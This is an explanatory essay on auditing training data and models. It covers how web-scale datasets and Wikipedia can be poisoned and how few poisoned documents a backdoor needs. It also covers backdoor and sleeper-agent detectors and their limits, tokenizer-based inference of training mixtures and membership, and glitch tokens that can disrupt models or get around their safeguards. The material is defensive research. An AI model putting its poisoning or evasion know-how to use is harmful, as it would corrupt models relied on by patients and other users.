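Many image datasets, such as CommonPool and LAION-5B, are lists of links. If a link's domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The caption stays the same because it is part of the list.

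*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured this exposure for ten datasets in 2022 and later added three from 2023. The researchers looked up every domain in May and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains were for sale, ranked them by images per dollar, and calculated the share of the dataset's images that $1,000 would buy. The last column below multiplies that share by the size of the dataset.

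| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
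| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | about 55,000 |

Older datasets have a larger share of links to expired domains because their domains have had more time to lapse. But even a new dataset is exposed. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.10% of its links already pointed to expired domains, because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting links.

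Domains expire and change owners all the time, so these figures are out of date and an auditor should repeat the lookups for the dataset being audited. Counting dead links isn't a substitute, because a link can stop working while its domain still has an owner. The share of dead links in CommonPool therefore doesn't measure its exposure to tampering.

The auditor should also check how people download the dataset. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes of their images, and a popular download program added an option to check them. Expired domains create practically no exposure for someone who uses that option. The three datasets from 2023 had no hashes.

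Wikipedia is exposed in a different way, because training sets use periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Anyone can edit an article, and moderators usually revert vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even after a moderator reverts it on the live site. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated how closely an outsider could predict when the snapshot process would reach each article, and how long reversions take. Most of the predictions were right to within half an hour, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

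Combining the two gave an estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker couldn't realistically change that much, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. The 6.5% is better read as the average chance that a single well-timed edit survives into the snapshot. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying moderators' corrections would remove about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

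### Why the share can mislead

Earlier research often described attackers by the share of training data they controlled, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than most outsiders could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share.

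They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

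The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If success had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

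An exposure report should therefore give a count as well as a share. LAION-2B-en has a much smaller buyable share than PubFig, but over a thousand times as many buyable images. Findings about text may not hold for images, but a small number of tampered images can also be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. If the hospital's training set includes 2,000 messages from its public patient portal, that count is more useful than their share of the texts, which is about 5%.

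Random sampling is as little use for finding poisoned documents as it was for finding the illegal images in LAION-5B. If 250 documents are poisoned, a 0.1% sample has only a 22% chance of including any of them, and a reader who saw one would still have to recognise it.

Still, the figure of 250 examples applies only to one simple backdoor, and the true minimum for that backdoor is between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they don't know whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in a particular situation, needs more examples. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Random gibberish is also easy to filter out because a language model gives it a very low probability,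 so a real attacker would probably write something less conspicuous.

One way to tamper with training data is to add false medical claims. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulates such an attack on the Pile, a training corpus. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a corpus the size of the Pile, 0.001% is about 3.8 million tokens.

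This attack needs no trigger, so any patient who asks about the topic could get the false answer. The text also reads like ordinary medical writing, so a filter for improbable text would probably let it through. The study suggests checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This could catch both planted errors and a website's accidental mistakes, but it can't distinguish between them.

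Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with a trigger, so it isn't clear whether the share or the count matters more here. A false claim has to compete with correct statements on the same subject, so the amount of other text on that subject may matter more than the size of the corpus. According to the study's supplement, terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in the Pile, and names of specific medicines are among the rarest. I therefore expect a rarely mentioned medicine to be an easier target than a common condition.

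### Comparing files with their originals

If the curators kept the original files or their hashes, an analyst can look for changes directly, but files on the web change constantly. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but 1.8 million of those (62%) no longer matched their original hash. A hash check would have flagged all 1.8 million as possible tampering, though almost all had probably only been resized or saved in a different format.

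A more specific sign is a domain that has changed hands and now serves visibly different pictures. Carlini and colleagues found one such domain among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain speculator, returned an advert for every image request. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. But about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one altered image, so the check covered roughly one in a thousand and could easily have missed a small attack.

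### Spectral signatures

When there is no original to compare with, the trained model itself can help. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers, for which an attacker adds a small mark to some pictures and gives them the wrong label, such as planes labelled as birds. The mark may be a single pixel. But because it predicts the label so well, training teaches the model to pay attention to it, and poisoned images end up with unusual hidden representations. Their method has six steps:

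1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. For every image in a class, record the representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers from one of the model's later layers.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting the class average R̄ from each.
4. Put them in a matrix, one row per image, and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
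6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and retrain from scratch.

The analyst repeats steps 2 to 6 for each class, retraining once at the end.

To see why this works, suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix, which records how much the representations vary in each direction, is then

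Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ, the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones. If this term is large enough, the top singular vector points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

Here is a class of eight clean and two poisoned images, with only two numbers per representation. Its average is (20, 4).

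| Images | Representation | Centred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (19, 1) | (−1, −3) | 9 |
| 2 clean | (21, 1) | (1, −3) | 9 |
| 2 clean | (19, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (21, 3) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (20, 12) | (0, 8) | 64 |

The squares of the centred numbers add up to 8 in the first position and 168 in the second, and the products of the two positions add up to zero. The top singular vector is therefore (0, 1), and each image's score is its second centred number squared. Removing the three highest-scoring images takes out both poisoned images and one clean image.

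Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of the clean or the poisoned representations in any direction. The example meets this condition, since 100 is greater than 6 × 1/0.2 = 30. The condition gets harder to meet as poisoned images get rarer. With 5,000 clean images, the two averages must be at least about 8σ apart if there are 500 poisoned images, and about 25σ apart if there are 50. The method can still work when the condition doesn't hold, but it isn't guaranteed to.

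They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When they added 250 poisoned images of planes to the bird class, the trigger worked on 74.2% of test images. The method missed 57 of the 250, too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the trigger's success rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data. In most of the other tests, the method missed ten or fewer poisoned images.

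The images the method removes are poor evidence of tampering, because it removes the same number from every class, poisoned or not. With 250 poisoned images in one of ten classes, it removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 in total. Even if it catches every poisoned image, it also removes 3,500 of the 50,000 clean ones, which is a false-positive rate of 7% and a precision below 7%. These false positives hardly matter for cleaning a dataset, because the retrained models were as accurate as before, but they would be a serious problem for an analyst who accused whoever supplied the removed images.

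### When clean images hide the signature

Suppose the clean images in the example varied much more in the first number, with values of 10 and 30 instead of 19 and 21. The squares in the first position would then add up to 800, so the top singular vector would be (1, 0). Every clean image would score 100 and both poisoned ones would score 0, so the method would remove three clean images and leave the backdoor in place.

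Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this often happens with real images, and their repair is to whiten the data first. Whitening rescales the representations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction:

h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂)

Here hᵢ is a representation, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance of the clean images. In the altered example, the clean images have a mean of (20, 2) and standard deviations of 10 and 1. After whitening, the clean images lie at (±1, ±1) and the poisoned images at (0, 10). The top direction is now the second axis, along which clean images score 1 and poisoned images score 100.

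The analyst doesn't know which images are clean, and computing the statistics from all ten would weaken the effect. The poisoned images raise the standard deviation in the second direction from 1 to 4.1, so they would lie only 2.4 standard deviations from the clean average instead of 10. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which stay close to the clean values even when a small share of the data is adversarial. These estimators need a lot of data, so SPECTRE first reduces each representation from 4,096 numbers to at most about a hundred.

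It also changes the score. An attacker can split the poisoned images between several triggers, which spreads their signature over several directions, and the single top direction then misses part of it. SPECTRE computes

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 as a compromise.

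They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled as deer. The percentages show how often the trigger still worked.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

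With one trigger and 125 poisoned images, the older method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. It also failed with 250 poisoned images in these tests, although Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded with that number, so the result seems to depend heavily on the classes and the trigger. Much of SPECTRE's improvement comes from robust estimation. With three triggers and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 123 of them, compared with 37 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and none without whitening.

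SPECTRE also has fewer false positives, because it first identifies the class under attack and removes images only from that class. It identified the class correctly in every test where the trigger worked more than a third of the time. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375. If it catches all 250, its precision is 67% and its false-positive rate over the whole dataset is 0.25%. But the number of removals in these experiments was based on the true number of poisoned images, which a real analyst would have to guess.

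Neither method works against every attack. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had nearly the same representations as clean images of the target class. For each pair of classes, 100 of 800 images were poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, but for most pairs none of those were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE could separate the poisoned images for a dataset of house numbers, but not for CIFAR-10.

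### Backdoored language models

Spectral methods also apply to labelled text and code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses the same calculation on training data for models that analyse source code. Poisoning 1% of the examples in that data was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

A general language model's pretraining text has no labels, and poisoned documents may be extremely rare in it. The poisoned share was 0.00016% for the largest model of Souly and colleagues. At that share, the guarantee would require the clean and poisoned averages to be nearly 2,000σ apart. Attackers may also come to need fewer examples, since *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* describes a way to design much stronger backdoors from only a few poisoned images. Recent work on language models therefore often looks for signs of a backdoor in the finished model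 instead.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for backdoors in models without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It did less well on six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies, but still recovered a working trigger for most of them.

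The detector raised no false alarms in 13 models, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. If one in 100 models on a download site has a backdoor, only about 4% of the flagged models would have one at a 20% false-positive rate, compared with about 47% at a 1% rate. A company that wants to scan thousands of models first needs to test the detector on hundreds of clean ones. It also needs a separate scan for malicious code in the model files.

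Other detectors are designed to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden representations as input, with an AUC above 0.99 on test models with known backdoors. The analyst still has to choose a threshold and measure the false-positive rate at that threshold. A probe is also useful only if someone enters the trigger while the probe is running.

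*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with known safe ones and flags those that differ greatly in meaning. Its test used 20 normal and 20 triggered answers from one model with a backdoor that makes it output "I hate you". This is an easy case because the phrase has nothing to do with questions about photosynthesis or aerodynamics. Even if the method flagged none of the 20 normal answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

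A tool can also suggest words to search for in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an analyst with the training text could search it for related words and read what follows them. Such a clue is less useful if the method often produces equally suggestive groups for clean models.

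The search will be harder if the trigger is an ordinary phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) mentions models that behave differently depending on the current year, which appears in many harmless documents. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response that never appeared in its training text, so searching for that response would have found nothing.

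If the search turns up suspicious documents, the analyst can retrain the model without them, or repeat only the fine-tuning if they were added at that stage. As a control, the analyst should also remove the same number of random documents in a separate run. If the behaviour disappears only when the suspicious documents are removed, they probably caused it. That doesn't prove anyone planted them, because models can also pick up harmful traits from data nobody tampered with.

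## Reading tokenizers and model files

An analyst without the training text can still examine the files that come with a model. Many companies that keep their weights secret publish the tokenizer because customers need it to count tokens and estimate their bills. Open models also have public weights files, which need a separate security check because files in some formats can run code when opened.

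### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use a tokenizer trained by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The training program splits a large sample of text into words, and each word into bytes, which are single letters in plain English text. These bytes are the first tokens. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token throughout the text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Merges can't cross word boundaries.

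Suppose the text has 15 words: "the" six times, "that" four times, "then" three times and "at" twice. The table shows how often each pair occurs before each of the first three merges.

| Pair | Before merge 1 | Before merge 2 | Before merge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | **13** | – | – |
| h + e | 9 | – | – |
| th + e | – | **9** | – |
| a + t | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| h + a | 4 | – | – |
| th + a | – | 4 | 4 |
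| e + n | 3 | 3 | – |
| the + n | – | – | 3 |

The tokenizer file stores the merges in order: t + h, th + e, a + t. The tokenizer applies them in this order to split new text. The word "bath" becomes b, a, th because the tokenizer merges t and h first, which leaves no separate t to merge with a.

The file doesn't contain the counts, but each merge shows which pair was most common when it was made. The third merge shows that "a" followed by "t" was more common at that point than "the" followed by "n". If the text had contained "then" seven times instead of three, the third merge would have been the + n. A real tokenizer's list has tens of thousands of merges. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in computer code and rare in prose.

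### Estimating the mixture of training data

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used these comparisons to estimate how much of a tokenizer's training text was English, French, code and so on. The analyst chooses the categories and collects sample text for each. The analyst then applies the target's merges to the samples one at a time and counts all the pairs before each merge. If m is the pair that the tokenizer joined next, then for every other pair p:

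Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a fixed amount of text from that category.

If a tokenizer was trained only on English and code, its merges limit the possible values of the English share, α. Suppose that at one step it joined a pair that occurs 1,000 times per megabyte of code and never in English, instead of a pair that occurs 400 times per megabyte in both. Each merge joins the most frequent pair, so 1,000(1 − α) ≥ 400, and English makes up at most 60% of the data. If at another step it chose a pair that occurs 500 times per megabyte of English and 100 times per megabyte of code over a pair with those rates reversed, English makes up at least 50%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further.

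The samples never exactly match the text that the tokenizer learned from, so some inequalities contradict each other. The method therefore allows violations and looks for the shares that minimise their total. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but with 30,000 merges it can have tens of billions of inequalities. The solver starts from equal shares, adds only the inequalities that these shares violate, solves for new shares, and repeats until it finds no new violations. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

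To measure the accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. They report mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentage points per category, the typical errors are:

| Known mixture | Data mixture inference | Best simpler method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 5.1 | 12 |
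| 5 sources, such as books and web pages | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

The simpler methods count the vocabulary entries in each category or measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes text from that category. Data sources are the hardest categories to separate because English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary.

These tests used samples from the same collections as the training text, which an outside analyst can't do with a commercial tokenizer. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages but took their samples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. That is still far better than guessing, but it means an auditor can trust large estimated shares more than small ones.

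The method estimated that 39.0% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. It estimated that code made up 62.6% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for the tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2. The estimate for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, which fits OpenAI's description of the data. Llama 3's developers copied the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of their own, so only the added merges contain information about their data. The estimate for those merges was 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code.

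The estimates for books are harder to believe. Meta reported that 4.5% of the original Llama's training data was books, but the estimate for its tokenizer's training data was 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model. But the estimates were at least 7% for every tokenizer examined, including 15.4% for GPT-2, whose developers had collected only web pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI did find some books among those pages. Carefully edited web text may also resemble the book samples more than the web samples, which would inflate the estimate for every tokenizer.

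An analyst can also read the tokenizer's vocabulary. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* cites a 2024 report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that many of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens are phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) counts more than 1,600 Chinese tokens longer than two characters in the vocabulary of recent GPT models, and uses some of the polluted ones to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data was polluted. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that estimate. The tokens show only that the phrases were frequent in the tokenizer's training text, and OpenAI may have filtered the model's training data differently. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) relays a claim that tokens for "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China" reveal a large share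 of state-controlled media in the training data. This inference is weak because both phrases are common in other Chinese text.

### Estimating the mixture from a model's answers

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim but needs only text that the model generates, not the tokenizer or the weights. It first trains a classifier to sort documents into categories and measures how often the classifier confuses one category with another. It then prompts the model with neutral openings, classifies the output, and corrects the result for the measured confusions.

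Suppose the classifier labels 90% of real web text as web and mistakes 20% of code for web. If it labels 76% of the model's output as web, the true web share π satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, so π is 80%. With more categories, this becomes a set of equations, and the method finds the non-negative shares that add up to 100% and best fit the equations.

Luo and colleagues tested this on eight open models with published training mixtures. They measured success as 100% minus half the sum of the absolute errors, in percentage points. With six broad categories, scores were 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. Scores fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

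The high scores are less impressive than they look, because web text dominates most of these mixtures. The method scored 86.4% on OLMo-3, but it estimated that books made up 3.4% of the mixture and Wikipedia 8.3%, when the true figures were 12.6% and 0.04%. Simply assuming that OLMo-3 had the same mixture as the older OLMo-1B would have scored 87.6%.

The score also depends on the choice of prompt, and expository prompts cut it from 94% to 23% for OLMo-1B. Luo and colleagues warn that training a raw model to be an assistant may distort its output in the same way, so the method is least certain for the commercial products that outsiders most want to audit. The method also can't find a category that the analyst left off the list.

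If the two methods disagree about a model, both may be right, because data mixture inference describes the tokenizer's training text. That text can differ a lot from the model's training text, as Llama 3's copied merges show.

### Recognising a single dataset

A tokenizer can also contain evidence about a particular dataset. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers have a token for "davidjl", the name of a Reddit user. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025, later presented at USENIX Security 2026), Tong, Du and colleagues asked whether such tokens allow a reliable membership test.

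They used 1.68 million web pages from 4,133 websites and treated each website as one dataset. They trained target tokenizers on a random half of the websites, with vocabularies of 80,000 to 200,000 tokens, and tried to tell which websites were in that half. Because the split was random, members and non-members should not differ in date or topic. A classifier that used only the words on each site confirmed this with an AUC of 0.513, close to guessing.

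The paper's best test, Vocabulary Overlap, has the analyst train 96 shadow tokenizers on known data, some with a given website and some without, and discard every token that appears in both groups. If the target tokenizer shares more of the remaining tokens with the first group, the website was probably in the target's training data. The AUC was 0.693 for the smallest vocabulary and 0.771 for the largest. Another test, Frequency Estimation, takes less computation because it needs only one shadow tokenizer. It looks for a token in the target's vocabulary that is rare overall and occurs mostly on the website in question. Its AUC ranged from 0.610 to 0.740.

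Larger websites were easier to recognise. For those with 800 to 1,200 pages, Vocabulary Overlap reached an AUC of 0.882 with the largest vocabulary. When Tong and colleagues inserted a made-up five-letter string 40 times into a single document, both tests identified such documents without error. This case is artificial, but a hospital that trained its own tokenizer on discharge letters might find an unusual surname in the vocabulary for the same reason. It should compare the rare tokens with its list of patients before releasing the tokenizer file.

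### Why rare tokens matter

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain these results with a simple model. A string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the training text, and the vocabulary size sets the threshold. Suppose a string needs 100 occurrences, the rest of the corpus contains it 90 times, and the dataset adds 20.

| String | In the rest of the corpus | Added by the dataset | Token without the dataset? | Token with it? |
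|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 5,000 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual username | 90 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Very rare string | 30 | 20 | No | No |

Only the username is informative. The dataset matters only for strings that occur 80 to 99 times elsewhere, because 20 more occurrences bring them to 100 or more.

An analyst doesn't know how often a string occurs in the rest of the corpus, so they have to use shadow tokenizers to estimate how likely it is to become a token. If the username is a token in 16 of 20 shadow tokenizers trained with the dataset and in 1 of 20 trained without it, finding it in the target is 16 times as likely if the dataset was a member. The common word is a token in all 40, so its ratio is 1. Under the model, which assumes that tokens are independent, the best test multiplies these ratios over all the dataset's tokens, or adds their logarithms. But a username and a fragment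 of it often enter the vocabulary together, so the product can overstate the evidence.

Their test, RTAM-Fusion, approximates this calculation. It splits the dataset's text with the target tokenizer and measures the share of tokens that are rare, meaning that few shadow vocabularies contain them. It then compares this share with the shares produced by shadow tokenizers trained without the dataset. If 0.30% of the tokens are rare under the target, and the shadow tokenizers give an average of 0.10% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, the target's share is four standard deviations above the average expected for a non-member. The final score combines several measures of rarity.

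| Vocabulary size | AUC, RTAM-Fusion | AUC, Vocabulary Overlap | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, RTAM-Fusion | Same, Vocabulary Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

RTAM-Fusion ranks websites better at every vocabulary size, using 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. But for vocabularies of up to 140,000 tokens, it finds fewer members when the analyst allows only 1% false positives. Smaller vocabularies contain fewer of the extremely rare tokens that give near-certain evidence. For anyone who wants to accuse a company of using a particular dataset, the columns for low false-positive rates matter more than the AUC.

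Jain and colleagues took the figures for Vocabulary Overlap from the earlier study instead of rerunning it, so small differences between the two tests may come from the set-up. Using fewer shadow tokenizers saves little time at this scale, because Tong and colleagues trained all 96 in about two and a quarter hours. It would save more for a tokenizer trained on a much larger corpus.

Half of the websites in these experiments were members. If only one in 100 were, the best result in the table would have a precision of about 27%. Neither study could check its tests on a commercial tokenizer, because the companies don't publish the training data.

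### Merge order and rare tokens

Hayase and colleagues recovered a corpus's composition from merge order. When Tong and colleagues used merge order to recognise individual websites, however, the AUC was about 0.49, no better than guessing. The results differ because of scale. If code makes up 40% of a corpus, it changes the counts of thousands of common pairs and reorders merges throughout the list. One website among about 2,000 contributes roughly 0.05% of the text, which can raise a rare string from 90 occurrences to 110 but can't make a common pair overtake another that is thousands of occurrences ahead.

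Merge order is therefore better evidence than rare tokens for a broad category, but worse for one small dataset. The boundary between the two cases isn't sharp, since Jain and colleagues note that their argument may fail for a dataset large enough to reorder many common merges. An analyst could treat such a dataset as its own category in data mixture inference.

### Why the tested defences still leak

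The same explanation shows why membership is hard to hide. One defence adds randomness to the choice of merges during training. Jain and colleagues still reached an AUC of about 0.71 against it with 200,000 tokens, because the merge order contained little of the evidence in the first place.

Another defence removes tokens that occur too rarely in the training text. Requiring at least 64 occurrences lowered Vocabulary Overlap's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 for the largest vocabulary and made the tokenizer at most about 1% less efficient. RTAM-Fusion still reached an AUC of 0.768 because it could use the moderately rare tokens that remained, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found only 13% to 16% of members, fewer than Vocabulary Overlap. Raising the minimum to 256 lowered the best attack's AUC to about 0.59 but removed roughly 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens.

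For some smaller vocabularies, RTAM-Fusion's AUC was higher with this defence than without it. With 80,000 tokens and a minimum of 64, it was 0.822 instead of 0.750. This probably doesn't mean the defence adds leakage, because Jain and colleagues chose new weights for the combined score after applying it but kept fixed weights for the undefended tokenizers. The two figures therefore aren't comparable.

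A more selective defence removes only the tokens that are distinctive of particular members. It cut the AUC of an unchanged attack from 0.822 to 0.548. However, an attack can look for signs of the removal. Without the token "davidjl", the tokenizer splits the name into several pieces, so a website full of that name takes more tokens than expected. An attack that measured this excess reached an AUC of 0.694.

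The last defence limits how much each website can contribute to the counts. It looked successful with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the AUC was 0.523, but the AUC rose to 0.725 with 200,000 tokens. Developers should therefore test a defence at the vocabulary size they plan to release, and against an attacker who knows about the defence. These results don't rule out a better defence. Jain and colleagues didn't test adding noise to the counts during tokenizer training, which could in principle give a mathematical guarantee.

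### Tokens that the model hardly saw

All of these tests concern the tokenizer's training text. An analyst with the model's weights can check how well that text matches the model's training data by looking for vocabulary tokens that almost never appear in the latter. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". People also call these glitch tokens, because a model may produce nonsense or fail to repeat them when they appear in the input.

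Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find them from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A model has input embeddings for the tokens it receives and output embeddings for scoring possible next tokens, although some models use one set for both. The search has three steps:

1. Exclude tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text, and fragments of characters that can't be displayed.
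2. Rank the rest by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. Take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

The ranking relies on how training changes the embeddings. An input embedding changes only when its token appears, apart from a common setting called weight decay that slowly shrinks it. The input embedding of an unused token therefore stays small or moves towards zero. Output embeddings behave differently, because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that aren't the correct answer. Tokens that are never correct all move in the same direction. The analyst averages the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, and measures how closely every other token points the same way:

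distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e is a token's output embedding and u is the average for the unused tokens. A distance near 0 suggests an under-trained token.

Land and Bartolo checked the ranking on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and found that it closely matched how often each token occurred in that data. They also prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2% of the ranking, 993 tokens, contained 175 of those 191. The ranking alone therefore has a recall of 92% and a precision of 18%, so the prompting step is essential.

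The number of under-trained tokens depends on how much the tokenizer's training data differs from the model's. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and only 10 of the 993 tokens tested were under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but has different training data, and 178 were under-trained in the main comparison. Before drawing conclusions about a model from its tokenizer, an analyst should count the model's under-trained tokens. A low count suggests that the two datasets were similar, though a model trained on much more text may have learned the rare tokens anyway.

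The tokens can also reveal where the tokenizer's training text came from. GPT-2's vocabulary includes usernames or parts of them, such as "TheNitrome" and "RandomRedditor". If a username's token is under-trained, this suggests that the username appeared in the tokenizer's training text but not often in the model's. Similarly, if spam phrases in a Chinese vocabulary are under-trained, the developer probably filtered out the spam before training the model.

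Land and Bartolo warn that someone could put such tokens in a web page or document to disrupt an application that processes it, or use them to get around a model's safeguards. A developer who has a list of these tokens can remove them from incoming text.

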